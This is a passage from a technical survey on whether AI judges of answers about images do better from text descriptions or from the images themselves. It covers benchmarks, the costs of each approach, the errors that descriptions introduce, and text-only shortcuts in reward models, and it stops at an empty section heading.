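The best two-step judge was slightly ahead of GPT-4V on both tests, but the margins are small. WebArena has 812 tasks, so a 1.5-point margin is about 12 tasks. The Android test used 120 tasks, with attempts by three agents and by people. Mixtral beat GPT-4 on the Android test when both used the same descriptions, even though GPT-4 is the stronger model. This suggests that differences of two or three points don't mean much.

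Another problem with the WebArena figures is that overall accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when most attempts fail. The agent completed only 15.6% of its tasks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would be useless but still right about 84% of the time, more often than any judge in the table.

The gap between Qwen-VL-chat on its own and the two-step judges is much larger. On Android, Qwen-VL-chat judged correctly 70.2% of the time, while Mixtral, working from Qwen-VL-chat's descriptions, judged correctly 92.9% of the time. The small model was apparently much better at reading a screen than at deciding whether the task was complete. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting the work, because the describer also had the fine-tuning and the text reader.

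Pan and colleagues then examined 30 wrong verdicts from each judge on WebArena. Details missing from the descriptions caused about 10% of the two-step judges' errors, and misread screenshots caused about 5% of GPT-4V's. Faulty reasoning caused about half of the errors with GPT-4 or GPT-4V and 70% with Mixtral. This pattern is consistent with the case for text-only judges. But a screen consists largely of text and standard buttons, which are much easier to describe completely than a photograph of a crowded street.

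In *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model write a note about each step an agent took on a phone. The same model then judged the attempt from the notes and the final screenshot. On 62 attempts, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right 83.9% of the time with the notes and 58.1% with the full series of screenshots instead. For GPT-4o, the figures were 80.6% and 79.0%, a difference of one attempt.

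Qwen seems to benefit mostly from having fewer images. It scored 82.2% with only the final screenshot and no notes. A judge of answers about a single photo doesn't have a long series of images to process, so this advantage of text probably doesn't apply.

A second version of the system checks whether the agent did anything unsafe and bases its final verdict on the notes alone. On 204 attempts, Qwen was right 71.1% of the time with this version and 56.4% with a simpler prompt that gave it the screenshots and actions. GPT-4o again gained only one point. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the notes may not explain all of Qwen's improvement.

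### A small text-only judge on VL-RewardBench

No one seems to have published a test of a strong recent language model judging from descriptions on VL-RewardBench. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, but its judge was small, an 8-billion-parameter text reward model called Tulu-2.5-RM. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision wrote the descriptions after seeing the question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

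| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2.5-RM, blind | 43.2 | 31.4 | 54.1 | 38.9 |
| Tulu-2.5-RM with description | 44.8 | 37.8 | 57.2 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision with image | 33.3 | 38.4 | 56.6 | 42.9 |
| Best merged model with image | 49.2 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 59.7 |

The descriptions raised the text judge's overall accuracy by about five points, to the level of the native judge, but both still did worse than guessing. On the hallucination pairs, a judge given neither the image nor a description picked the wrong answer more than two thirds of the time. The wrong answers must therefore usually read better, which helps explain the low accuracy. The benchmark's filter evidently produced pairs that are hard for text-only judges too.

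The merged model is the more interesting comparison because Li and colleagues built it from the same two models, both trained from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated how training had changed each model's weights, then combined the two sets of changes in one model. In the best version, they discarded a random part of the changes and scaled up the rest. The merged model had Llama's vision and at least some of Tulu's judging skill, without further training.

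With the image, the merged model scored 59.7%, almost 16 points more than the same two models connected by a description. Its score fell to 44.5% without the image, so it was using the image when it had it. The comparison may favor the merged model, since the researchers chose the merging settings on 400 pairs from RLAIF-V, one of the benchmark's sources. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the descriptions left out a lot of useful information.

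Descriptions did better in one of the other tests. Llama wrote eight answers to each question, and each judge chose the one it rated highest. On exam questions shown as screenshots or photos, the text judge with descriptions chose a correct answer 23.4% of the time, compared with 22.7% for the best merged model and 18.4% for random choice. On questions about text in photographs, it chose correctly only 43.2% of the time, worse than random choice (48.2%) and far below the best merged model (64.2%). The answer to such a question can depend on a brand name or a street number, which a general description can easily omit.

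This is poor support for describe-then-judge, but it's also weak evidence about what a good describer and a frontier language model could do together, because nobody would choose either of these models for the job today.

### Descriptions that people can check

When a text-only judge gives a surprising verdict, a reviewer can see everything it was told about the image. If the verdict is wrong, the reviewer can trace the mistake to the describer when the description is inaccurate, or to the judge when the description is accurate and covers the disputed point. A vision-language judge can explain its verdict too, but the explanation may not show what it took from the image. In about 10% of the correct verdicts that Pan and colleagues examined, the reasoning was wrong. Text-only judges can also reason badly, but the reviewer knows what evidence they had.

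A description is also easy to correct. Pan and colleagues used GPT-4V to draft descriptions for training their describer, and people then removed or repaired the ones with obvious errors. In an evaluation set, correcting one description improves the evidence for every answer about that image. A developer can't change how a native judge processes an image without retraining it. The simplest remedy is to add a written note to the prompt, but then the judge is using both the image and a description.

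Review has limits, because omissions are harder to catch than invented details. A reviewer looking at the image will probably notice if the description mentions a dog that isn't there, but will find it much harder to notice that the description leaves out a small sign, unless they already know that an answer depends on it.

Telling the describer what matters can also make its descriptions less accurate. Pan and colleagues withheld the agent's instruction from their describer because, when given the instruction, it more often invented details that would have been relevant. This is a problem for describe-then-judge, since a describer without the instruction is more likely to leave out the detail the judgment depends on.

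### What reuse saves

Processing images takes a judge a lot of compute. *VisionThink* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL turns a 2048-by-1024-pixel photo into 2,678 visual tokens. A description of a few hundred words uses far fewer tokens, and the describer has to process the image only once.

How much this saves depends on how many answers there are. Suppose that:

- the question and judging instructions take 300 tokens and each answer takes 200
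- the describer's prompt takes 100 tokens and the description 400
- each verdict takes 150 tokens
- all the models charge the same rates, and a written token costs five times as much as a token read.

If one unit is the price of reading one token, a native judge then costs 2,678 + 500 + 750 = 3,928 units per answer. Describe-then-judge costs 4,778 units for the description, plus 1,650 for each answer.

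| Answers per image | Native judge | Describe-then-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,928 | 6,428 |
| 2 | 7,856 | 8,078 |
| 3 | 11,784 | 9,728 |
| 16 | 62,848 | 31,178 |

Writing a description costs more than it saves if the judge scores only one answer. It starts to save money at three answers, and at 16 it halves the total cost. Training often involves this many answers. Yang and colleagues, for example, sample 16 for every question. Developers can reuse descriptions for even longer in evaluation, because they run each new model on the same images.

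The saving in the table could disappear if the native judge used a smaller image. Yang and colleagues found that cutting the visual tokens by three quarters made little difference on most of the everyday benchmarks they tried. With about 670 visual tokens, judging 16 answers natively takes 30,720 units, slightly less than using a description. But the smaller images greatly reduced accuracy on charts and on reading text, so descriptions save the most on detailed charts and documents, which are also the hardest images to describe in 400 tokens.

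Developers who run their own native judge can also process the image once and reuse the stored result for every answer, if the image comes first in the prompt. Text-only judges may then have little cost advantage left.

Reuse also limits what a description can contain. An answer-aware description covers what the candidate answers claim, so a new answer with a new claim may need a new description. General descriptions therefore save the most work through reuse, but they are also the most likely to leave out the detail needed to judge an answer.

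Where the models can run sometimes matters more than their price. Pan and colleagues valued the two-step judge partly because they could build it from open models and run it locally, whereas GPT-4V was available only through a paid service.

### Checking against a known answer

Text-only judges are also common in training because they can check a model's answers against known ones without a description. In VisionThink, Yang and colleagues train a vision-language model on questions with known answers. A language model that receives neither the image nor a description compares each new answer with the known one and returns 1 if it's correct and 0 if it isn't.

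The researchers chose a language model to check answers because correct answers to everyday questions vary too much in wording for a program to match exactly. They kept the check to text so that a vision-language model's misreadings wouldn't affect the reward. In a version trained with full-size images, scores rose from 61.6 to 67.5 on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, and from 68.2 to 71.2 on MathVista, a mathematics test.

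A text-only judge can work well with a known answer because someone has already looked at the image and written down the detail that decides the question. The judge only has to check whether two texts agree. A description may omit that detail, so good results with known answers are very weak evidence of how well descriptions work.

The two methods also make different errors. Suppose a chart shows that sales peaked in 2019 at 3.1 million, and an answer gives the right year but puts sales at 4.2 million. A judge whose only reference is "2019" would probably accept the answer, while a judge with a description that lists the values could catch the invented figure. But if the describer misread the tallest bar, a judge relying on the description may reject a correct answer. Some evaluators, including Sun and colleagues in 2023, have combined the methods.

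Developers still use text-only judges where a reference answer would not be enough. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) study models that answer a question as if the image supported it when the image is blank or shows something else. Their judge, GPT-5.5, reads the question, the model's response and a caption of the image written by Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers tested 15 trained versions of various models on the same 1,000 questions, so they could reuse the captions for every version.

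They also checked whether captions were good enough by giving GPT-5.5 the images instead. Its verdict was the same on 97.9% of 12,000 responses to blank or wrong images. This is some of the best evidence that a strong current model can almost always reach the same verdict from short captions as from the images.

Its agreement with people was much lower, at 0.628 after correcting for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This was measured on 420 human-labelled responses. The judge caught about 96% of the failures that people identified, but people considered only about 60% of the responses it flagged to be failures. The labelled responses came from a different part of the data, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But replacing the captions with images changed so few verdicts that the captions probably weren't the main cause of the disagreement.

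Captions suit this task unusually well. A third of the 12,000 responses concerned a plain black image, and another third concerned an image from a different field, such as a document in place of a chest X-ray. A one-sentence caption usually reveals that kind of mismatch, but it's much less likely to show whether an X-ray contains a small fracture or whether a shelf holds eleven books or twelve.

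## What a description leaves out

How well describe-then-judge works depends on whether the description includes the detail that separates the two answers. There is a short mathematical argument for giving an ideal judge the image rather than a description. Real judges fall well short of ideal, so we also need to know what descriptions get wrong and how often.

### The information argument

Information theory measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. If either answer in a pair is equally likely to be the better one, learning the correct verdict is worth one bit. For a given question and pair of answers, the data-processing inequality states:

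information(description; verdict) ≤ information(image; verdict)

An ideal judge with the image can always do at least as well as a text-only judge with a description, because it could write the same description itself and then give the same verdict. This remains true if the describer also has the question and the answers, because the judge with the image has them too. It can be false if the describer has information about the scene that isn't in the image, such as a photographer's note about where they took the picture.

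A description can also be as useful to a judge as the photo, even if it leaves out nearly everything in the photo. A verdict between two responses is at most one bit, and in the park-bench case a note that no name is visible is enough to decide it. The same description would be useless for another pair of responses if the verdict depended on the colour of the bench.

The inequality assumes a judge that can extract everything its input contains. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original, since unlimited computing power could in principle decrypt it, but a reader learns almost nothing until someone does. Decryption helps the reader even though it adds no information in the mathematical sense.

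They therefore define information relative to a family of models, V, that the reader is able to use:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here X is the evidence and Y is the verdict to be predicted. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average prediction loss that any model in the family can reach with X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. Suppose the best available judge is right 60% of the time with the image, and its stated confidence matches. The image then reduces its uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.97 bits, a gain of only 0.03 bits. If a description raises its accuracy and confidence to 80%, the gain is 0.28 bits. The image already contained everything in the description, but the judge couldn't use that information without the description.

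There is some evidence that the language part of a vision-language model relies too heavily on what is usually true. *MJ1* (2026) cites work in which this made such models do far worse on visual tasks than their own vision encoders. A description puts the visual facts into text, which a language model handles well. However, the textbook *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) points out that processing can reduce noise and make a calculation manageable but can't replace missing data.

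So in theory, either method could perform better. Describe-then-judge loses any information the describer leaves out or gets wrong, but it helps if the judge can do things with text that it couldn't do with the image.

### Omissions, false details and lost precision

Imagine a photo of a kitchen shelf with eleven jars, one of them labelled "cumin". There is no clock.

If the description doesn't mention the label, the judge can't check an answer that names the spice, and it may accept an invented name, as happened with the park. A judge can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct answer for mentioning the cumin, because it treats anything missing from the description as missing from the image.

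A false detail in the description does more damage than a missing one. If the description mentions a clock above the shelf and the image has none, the judge will probably prefer an answer that includes the clock to one that correctly leaves it out. A judge that guessed between the two would be right half the time. A stronger text-only judge may do worse than a weaker one in these cases, since it follows the description more faithfully.

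Descriptions also lose precision. "About a dozen jars" is a fair description of eleven, but it makes twelve look like the right answer. "Several jars" fits either number, so the judge has to guess. Detail is also lost when "on the right" replaces an exact position or "a label" replaces the label's text. None of these phrases is false, so someone checking the description for errors would probably let them pass.

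*Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) sorts the false details in model-written captions into four main types: colour, spatial relationships, quantity and specific features. Some come from habits of language. For example, one caption adds that the envelopes in a picture are probably for mailing, apparently because "envelopes" and "mailing" often occur together. False details make up only a small part of each caption, but a single detail often decides between two answers.

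A poor description may mislead even a judge that has the image. In *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026), adding a model's own caption to its prompt lowered its accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and hallucination, by nearly ten points. The captions helped with questions about the image as a whole, but they turned many correct answers to questions about details into wrong ones. A text-only judge cannot check the caption against the image, so it is presumably at least as easily misled.

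### What a description would need to contain

Li and colleagues tagged 895 of the hallucination and general pairs in VL-RewardBench by type of error, which gives some idea of which details matter.

| Type of error | Pairs | What a description would need |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 531 | Every object present, or a note that a particular object is absent |
| Recognition | 184 | The exact text, positions, type of scene or identity of a face |
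| Attribute | 69 | The colour, material or state of the right object |
| Counting | 60 | An exact number for the right kind of object |
| Other | 51 | Varies |

Existence errors make up 59% of the tags, and they are hard to catch from a description. A describer can note that a kitchen has no clock, but it can't list everything that is missing. Unless the describer is given the answers' claims, the judge has to infer that an object is absent because the description doesn't mention it.

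The more thorough the describer, the safer it is to infer that an object missing from the description is also missing from the image. Suppose that half of the answers that mention a clock are about images that contain one. If the describer mentions 80% of the objects present and never invents any, a clock missing from the description is also missing from the image 83% of the time (0.5 ÷ 0.6). If it mentions only 40% of them, the figure falls to 63%. An omission is therefore better evidence of absence for a sofa than for a teaspoon, because a describer is more likely to mention large objects.

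Native judges struggle with these pairs too. GPT-4o-mini got 67.9% of the existence pairs wrong and Qwen2-VL-7B got 80.9% of the recognition pairs wrong, while the average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that perception is the main bottleneck. It may be, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the benchmark filtered the tagged pairs for hard cases and didn't filter the reasoning pairs. The tags are more useful for identifying which details an answer can get wrong than for estimating how often judges miss them.

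### Testing a description with questions

One way to test whether a description is good enough is to give it to a language model without the image, then ask the model questions that the image would answer. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such test discussed here, with 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. The images include ordinary photos, documents, shopping pages and scenes that a robot might encounter.

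Three OpenAI models wrote the questions. The researchers then discarded any question that a language model could answer better than chance without the image or a caption. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the remaining questions with the image. If either disagreed with the proposed answer or flagged a problem, a person reviewed the question.

In the test, each vision-language model describes the images, and Qwen2.5-72B answers the questions from the descriptions alone. Except on yes/no questions, Qwen can also choose "cannot answer from the caption", which scores slightly more than a random guess would on average. With four options, for example, it scores 0.30 points, while a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

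GPT-5 answered close to 98% of the questions correctly from the images. Qwen, working only from GPT-5's descriptions, scored about nine points lower. The gap was 5 points on shopping pages and 14 on robot scenes. The table gives results for ordinary photos, where the instruction was simply to describe the image in detail.

| Describer | Right | Cannot answer | Wrong | Points lost compared with the image |
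|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 7% | 6% | 11 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 84% | 8% | 8% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 18% | 11% | 19 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 58% | 29% | 13% | 34 |

The two middle columns are estimates, calculated from the partial credit by assuming four options per question. The published "cannot answer" rates seem to leave out yes/no questions, since for some models those rates and the correct-answer rates add up to more than 100%.

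Being good at answering questions about images doesn't make a model good at describing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were only 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but 17.2 points apart when Qwen answered from their descriptions. A developer choosing a model to describe images should test its descriptions directly.

GPT-5's loss is probably somewhat overstated, because GPT-5 helped write and check the questions, so they are skewed towards ones it can answer from the image. A better reader might also get more out of the same descriptions. These models are all at least a year old, and newer describers may well lose less.

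Omissions and false details are harder to separate than the table suggests. On average across describers, Qwen chose "cannot answer" on 32.5% of questions about the attributes of objects in photos and 30.6% of spatial questions. It did so on only 4.3% of questions about whether an object was present, although the average score on those was just 77.7%. The wrong answers may come from omissions as well as false details, because many of these questions are probably yes/no. If the description doesn't mention a street sign, the reader still has to answer yes or no, and may get it wrong.

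*Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025) uses a test that better separates invented objects from omitted ones. GPT-4o reads a caption and answers yes-or-no questions from the POPE benchmark about whether particular objects are in the image. Some questions are about absent objects that usually appear alongside those in the image, such as a clock in a kitchen. Low precision (many of the "yes" answers are wrong) suggests that the caption invents objects, and low recall (many objects in the image are not confirmed) suggests that it leaves objects out.

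A describer can improve in coverage without improving much in factuality. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter describer with a question-based reward. On a separate captioning benchmark, its coverage score rose from 59.3 to 73.7, above the 69.7 of a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its factuality score rose only from 79.3 to 80.5, below the larger model's 83.8. When a small language model answered 11 benchmarks from the descriptions, both describers averaged 48.3%, up from 39.9% for the small describer before this training, so the average did not reflect their difference in factuality.

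### When to write the description

A describer can write its description before seeing the question, after seeing it, or after also seeing the answers. For the kitchen shelf, a general description might mention some jars and a wooden shelf. A describer that has seen a question about the number of jars can count them, and one that has also seen an answer mentioning a clock can check whether there is one.

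Longer general descriptions help only up to a point. In CaptionQA, going from captions of about 20 words to more than 300 raised accuracy by an average of 34 points, but adding another 150 words or so raised it by less than half a point. Yang and colleagues also gave the describing models a checklist of everything the questions might cover, such as colour, material and position. This produced the longest descriptions, but accuracy fell in 23 of 25 categories, by about 11 points on average. GPT-5's score on documents dropped from 90.0% to 72.4%. The models tended to fill in the checklist with little detail under each heading.

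Knowing the question helps more. In *Prism*, Qiao, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested describers on MMStar, a benchmark of questions that require the image. GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the descriptions. They first asked for a general description of the objects, relationships, positions and text. In a second version, a language model that had seen the question but not the image added an instruction about what to look at.

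With that instruction, accuracy using GPT-4o's descriptions rose from 48.4% to 54.5%, and from 41.6% to 51.6% on questions about fine details. But the instruction made results with Gemini Pro's descriptions slightly worse on fine details, and accuracy on science and technology questions fell from 23.2% to 19.2%.

When GPT-4o also answered the MMStar questions, it scored 61% from its own descriptions and 61.6% from the images. That drop is much smaller than GPT-5's on CaptionQA, but the tests differ. MMStar questions require reasoning as well as perception, and GPT-4o gets many of them wrong even with the image. The descriptions may have made it miss some questions and helped it answer others, leaving the total almost unchanged. On CaptionQA, GPT-5 made almost no errors with the image, so descriptions had little room to help, and nearly every missing detail lowered its score.

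A question-aware description can also give the judge less text to read. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025) used GPT-4o to describe the images in exam questions, and the descriptions tended to be much shorter when GPT-4o was shown the question.

The describer may supply what the prompt leads it to expect, so Pan and colleagues hid the agent's instruction from their describer. Qiao and colleagues found a useful compromise by telling the language model not to reveal the question or the options to the describer. If the question asks for the value of the smallest bar in a chart, the describer is told to report the heights and values of all the bars, which directs it to the relevant part of the image without indicating which bar matters.

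Answer-aware descriptions increase both the benefit and the risk. They make existence errors much easier to catch, because the describer can check for the one disputed object instead of listing everything in the room. But the describer is also given the candidate's false claim. If it writes that there is a clock because the answer mentioned one, the judge will get what looks like independent confirmation. A general description can contain the same mistake, since kitchens often have clocks, but the describer didn't copy it from the answer. Zou and colleagues address this by having the judge correct the candidate answers against the image, which a later section covers.

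Neutral prompts probably reduce the risk that the describer copies a false claim from a candidate answer. For example, "List everything on the wall" doesn't suggest a clock the way "Is there a clock on the wall?" does. The describer can also check claims from both answers without being told which answer each came from. None of the studies above measures how often describers copy false claims, so it's hard to say how large the problem is.

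### An invented example with 100 pairs

The following example shows how good a description has to be. Except where noted, the numbers are invented.

Suppose a developer has 100 answer pairs, and some of them can't be judged reliably without the image. On the others, the text-only judge is right 90% of the time and the native judge 87%, a gap similar to the one on text benchmarks. On the pairs that need the image, the text-only judge is right:

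- 90% of the time if the description gives the deciding detail correctly
- 50% of the time if the description leaves it out
- 10% of the time if the description gets it wrong.

If the description is correct for a share c of these pairs and false for a share e, the judge's accuracy on them is:

0.50 + 0.40 × (c − e)

One false detail therefore cancels out one correct detail, so we call c − e the net coverage. The table shows the net coverage at which the two methods get the same number of pairs right. Describe-then-judge gets more right when net coverage is above that level.

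| Native judge's accuracy on pairs that need the image | 20 of 100 pairs need the image | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 43% | 48% |
| 80% | 45% | 68% | 73% |
| 90% | 70% | 93% | 98% |

The CaptionQA results for photos give a rough idea of how much current describers can cover. If right answers count as correct details and wrong answers as false ones, net coverage is about 81% for GPT-5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 45% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. If half of the 100 pairs need the image and the native judge is right on 80% of those, it gets 83.5 pairs right overall. The text-only judge gets about 86 right with GPT-5's descriptions, 82 with Claude's and 79 with LLaVA's.

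With the best describer, the text-only judge beats the native judge by a small margin. If the native judge's accuracy on the pairs that need the image rose to 90%, it would get 88.5 right, more than the text-only judge gets with any of these describers. With perfect descriptions, the text-only judge would get 90.

Suppose general descriptions give the relevant detail correctly for 70% of the pairs that need the image, give it incorrectly for 10% and omit it for 20%. Answer-aware descriptions add all the missing details, but half of them are false. The correct share rises to 80% and the false share to 20%, so net coverage (correct minus false) stays at 60% and the judge gains nothing. In this example, asking a describer to fill the gaps helps only if more than half of the new details are correct.

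That threshold assumes that the judge guesses at random when the description lacks the relevant detail. On hard pairs it may do worse than chance, as the small text-only judge in the model-merging tests did without a description. If the judge is right only 30% of the time without the detail, adding one helps on average if it has more than a one in four chance of being correct. An answer-aware description could then be useful even from a describer that often repeats false claims, though the same describer would make verdicts on easier pairs worse.

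## Whether native judges use the image

The image gives a native judge an advantage only if it changes the judge's verdicts. The invented example with 100 answer pairs assumed that a native judge is right on 70% to 90% of the pairs that need the image. If its verdicts depend mostly on how the answers read, its accuracy on those pairs is closer to its blind baseline, and a text-only judge with even a mediocre description could be more accurate.

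Researchers have tested whether native judges use the image by removing or editing it, and by putting errors into the answers. Most native judges do worse on these tests than their benchmark scores would suggest, but some of the tests underestimate how much the judges use the image.

### Accuracy with and without the image

Zou and colleagues gave six vision-language models the same answer pairs with and without the image. The image reliance score is the difference between the two accuracies. The table gives accuracy in percent and the score in points.

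| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge: without | with | score | VL-RewardBench: without | with | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 | 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.94 | 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 62.46 | 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 | 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 | 44.76 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 | 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 | 48.83 | 2.52 |
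| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 | 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 | 56.01 | 1.88 |

GPT-4o judged about 77 more of the 7,756 MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs correctly with the image than without it, and about 40 more of the 1,247 VL-RewardBench pairs. Two of the LLaVA models did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image. GPT-4V's 2024 results without the image suggested a similar pattern, but they covered only a few hundred pairs.

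These scores are net figures, so they don't measure how many verdicts the image changed. If the image corrects 15 verdicts out of 100 and makes 14 others wrong, the score is one point, the same as if it had corrected one verdict and left the other 99 unchanged. The judge in the first case uses the image a lot, though not very well.

### A preference for the more informative answer

Zou and colleagues trace the small scores to the instructions judges usually get, which ask them to consider accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. A judge can assess all of these from the text except accuracy, which requires the image.

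To test this, they dropped accuracy from the list and had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. People who did the same for 100 pairs from each benchmark agreed with GPT-4o on 91% and 94% of them. The researchers then split the pairs by whether the answer that humans preferred was the more informative one:

informativeness bias = accuracy when the preferred answer is more informative − accuracy when it is less informative

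On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, a bias of 59 points. Its overall accuracy looks respectable because the second group makes up only 32% of the benchmark:

0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 ≈ 66%

With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the same judge would score about ten points lower:

0.50 × 85.3 + 0.50 × 26.3 ≈ 56%

A judge that always picked the more informative answer would score 68% on the original mix, slightly more than any of the study's eight judges scored with the image and a standard prompt. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 67.6%.

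The table shows the split for five of the judges, in percent. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Judge | Preferred answer more informative | Preferred answer less informative | Accuracy on an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 56 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 56 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 57 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 60 |
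| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 54 |

A judge with low bias isn't necessarily good, since one that chose at random would have no bias. Phi-4-multimodal has the lowest bias in the table but would do worst on an even split of hard and easy pairs, because it matches Gemini-2.5-Flash on the hard ones and is much weaker on the easy ones.

Mistakes in the human labels could inflate the measured bias. Suppose the more informative answer is better in 750 of 1,000 pairs, and annotators mislabel 10% of all pairs at random. They then mark the less informative answer as better in 300 pairs, 75 of them wrongly. A perfect judge would score 96% on pairs where the more informative answer is marked as better and 75% on the rest, which looks like a bias of 21 points. Zou and colleagues corrected the errors they found, and GPT-4o's 26.3% is far below 75%, so labelling mistakes can explain only part of its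 bias.

Length doesn't explain all of the bias either, even though more informative answers tend to be longer. The researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair without adding information, then kept the pairs whose lengths differed by no more than five words. GPT-4o's bias on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. Padding makes an answer repetitive, though, so some of the remaining bias may come from judges reasonably scoring padded answers lower.

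The image helps where it should, on pairs where the more informative answer is wrong. Every judge's image reliance score was higher on these pairs, and removing the image increased the bias by up to 18.6 points. An overall score can hide most of this benefit. For example, if a judge had that 18.6-point increase and an overall image reliance score of 2 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge, the image would raise its accuracy by about 15 points on the 32% of pairs where the more informative answer is wrong and lower it by about 4 points on the rest.

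### Seeing a detail without using it

The judge in the park-bench case could answer the question correctly but still preferred the invented name. Zou and colleagues give several more examples but don't measure how common this is.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured whether judges use the image. They took good answers from MLLM-as-a-Judge and made a copy of each that contained a false visual detail, such as a wrong colour or count, but kept the reasoning intact. The judge then chose between the two, and the correct choice was the original. They also asked the judge directly about the image to check whether it could see the detail.

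Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the wrong answer in 30.5% of cases. In 14.0% of cases it also got the direct question wrong, so it had probably misread the image. In the other 16.4% it answered the direct question correctly but still failed to prefer the accurate answer. Flex-Judge, the judge trained mostly on text, made fewer errors overall (23.5%), but in 60% of those errors it had answered the direct question correctly.

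Answering a direct question is easier than judging a long answer, because the question specifies which detail to check, whereas a judge has to work out which of the answer's claims to check. Some of these errors may therefore occur because the judge never checked the detail, rather than because it checked and then ignored the result. Asking a direct question might help in either case, since the reply would put the missing fact into text.

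Park and colleagues also made copies with both flawed reasoning and a false visual detail. The untrained judges rejected these more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell by over ten points when only the visual detail was wrong. A judge can therefore score well on ordinary answer pairs partly by spotting bad reasoning, which doesn't require the image.

### Text-only shortcuts in trained reward models

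Training on human preferences should teach a reward model to use the image, but only if the training pairs require it. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained three native reward models, one on each of the preference datasets VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. Each model started from InternVL2-8B and used a scalar head. They then tested each model on new pairs from all three datasets.

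The models averaged 91.4% on pairs from the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. The gap was largest for the model trained on POVID, which scored 100% on POVID and as low as 47.8% on the other datasets.

The researchers also repeated the in-distribution tests without images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
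|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| With images | Without images | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 points |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 points |

Models trained with images lost only 2.8 points on average when tested without them. Models that never received an image did even better on the same test, so almost everything needed to predict these preferences is in the text. A text-only reward model in a describe-then-judge setup could therefore reach 85% on VLFeedback with a useless description, and its developers might wrongly credit the description.

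POVID's rejected answers show how such a shortcut arises. POVID creates them by adding false details to correct answers, which often introduces description the question didn't ask for. A model can learn to mark down unrequested description without checking whether it's true. This habit can make it a worse judge on other data. The preferred answer is the longer one in only 31.5% of POVID pairs, compared with 67.8% in RLHF-V. But length is only one clue, since the text-only models did almost as well on pairs with balanced lengths.

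To see how much the native models depended on such clues, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set into the pairs that the text-only model trained on the same data got right and the pairs it got wrong. The native model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group. Some gap would be normal even for a model that used the image well, because mislabelled pairs and pairs that are hard for any model tend to fall in that group. But a gap of almost 40 points suggests that the two models often rely on the same clues.

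Their remedy gives more weight to training pairs that the text alone can't settle. They train a native model and a text-only copy side by side, and multiply the native model's loss on each pair by:

weight = L_text / (L_image + L_text)

L_image is the native model's pairwise loss and L_text is the copy's. Suppose the native model's loss is 0.3 on each of two pairs. If the copy's loss is 0.1 on the first pair and 0.9 on the second, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so the second pair counts three times as much. Developers discard the copy after training, so the reward model needs no extra compute to run.

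Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on unfamiliar datasets but fell from 91.4% to 90.2% on familiar ones. Smaller versions of the model gained six to seven points on unfamiliar data. The method also improved answer selection. On MM-Vet, the answering model scored 43.4 without any selection. Using the standard RLHF-V reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to each question lowered the score to 39.9, while using the reweighted version raised it to 44.5.

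So these models relied too little on images at least partly because of their training data, and developers can reduce the problem without giving the judge a description.

### Testing a judge by editing the image

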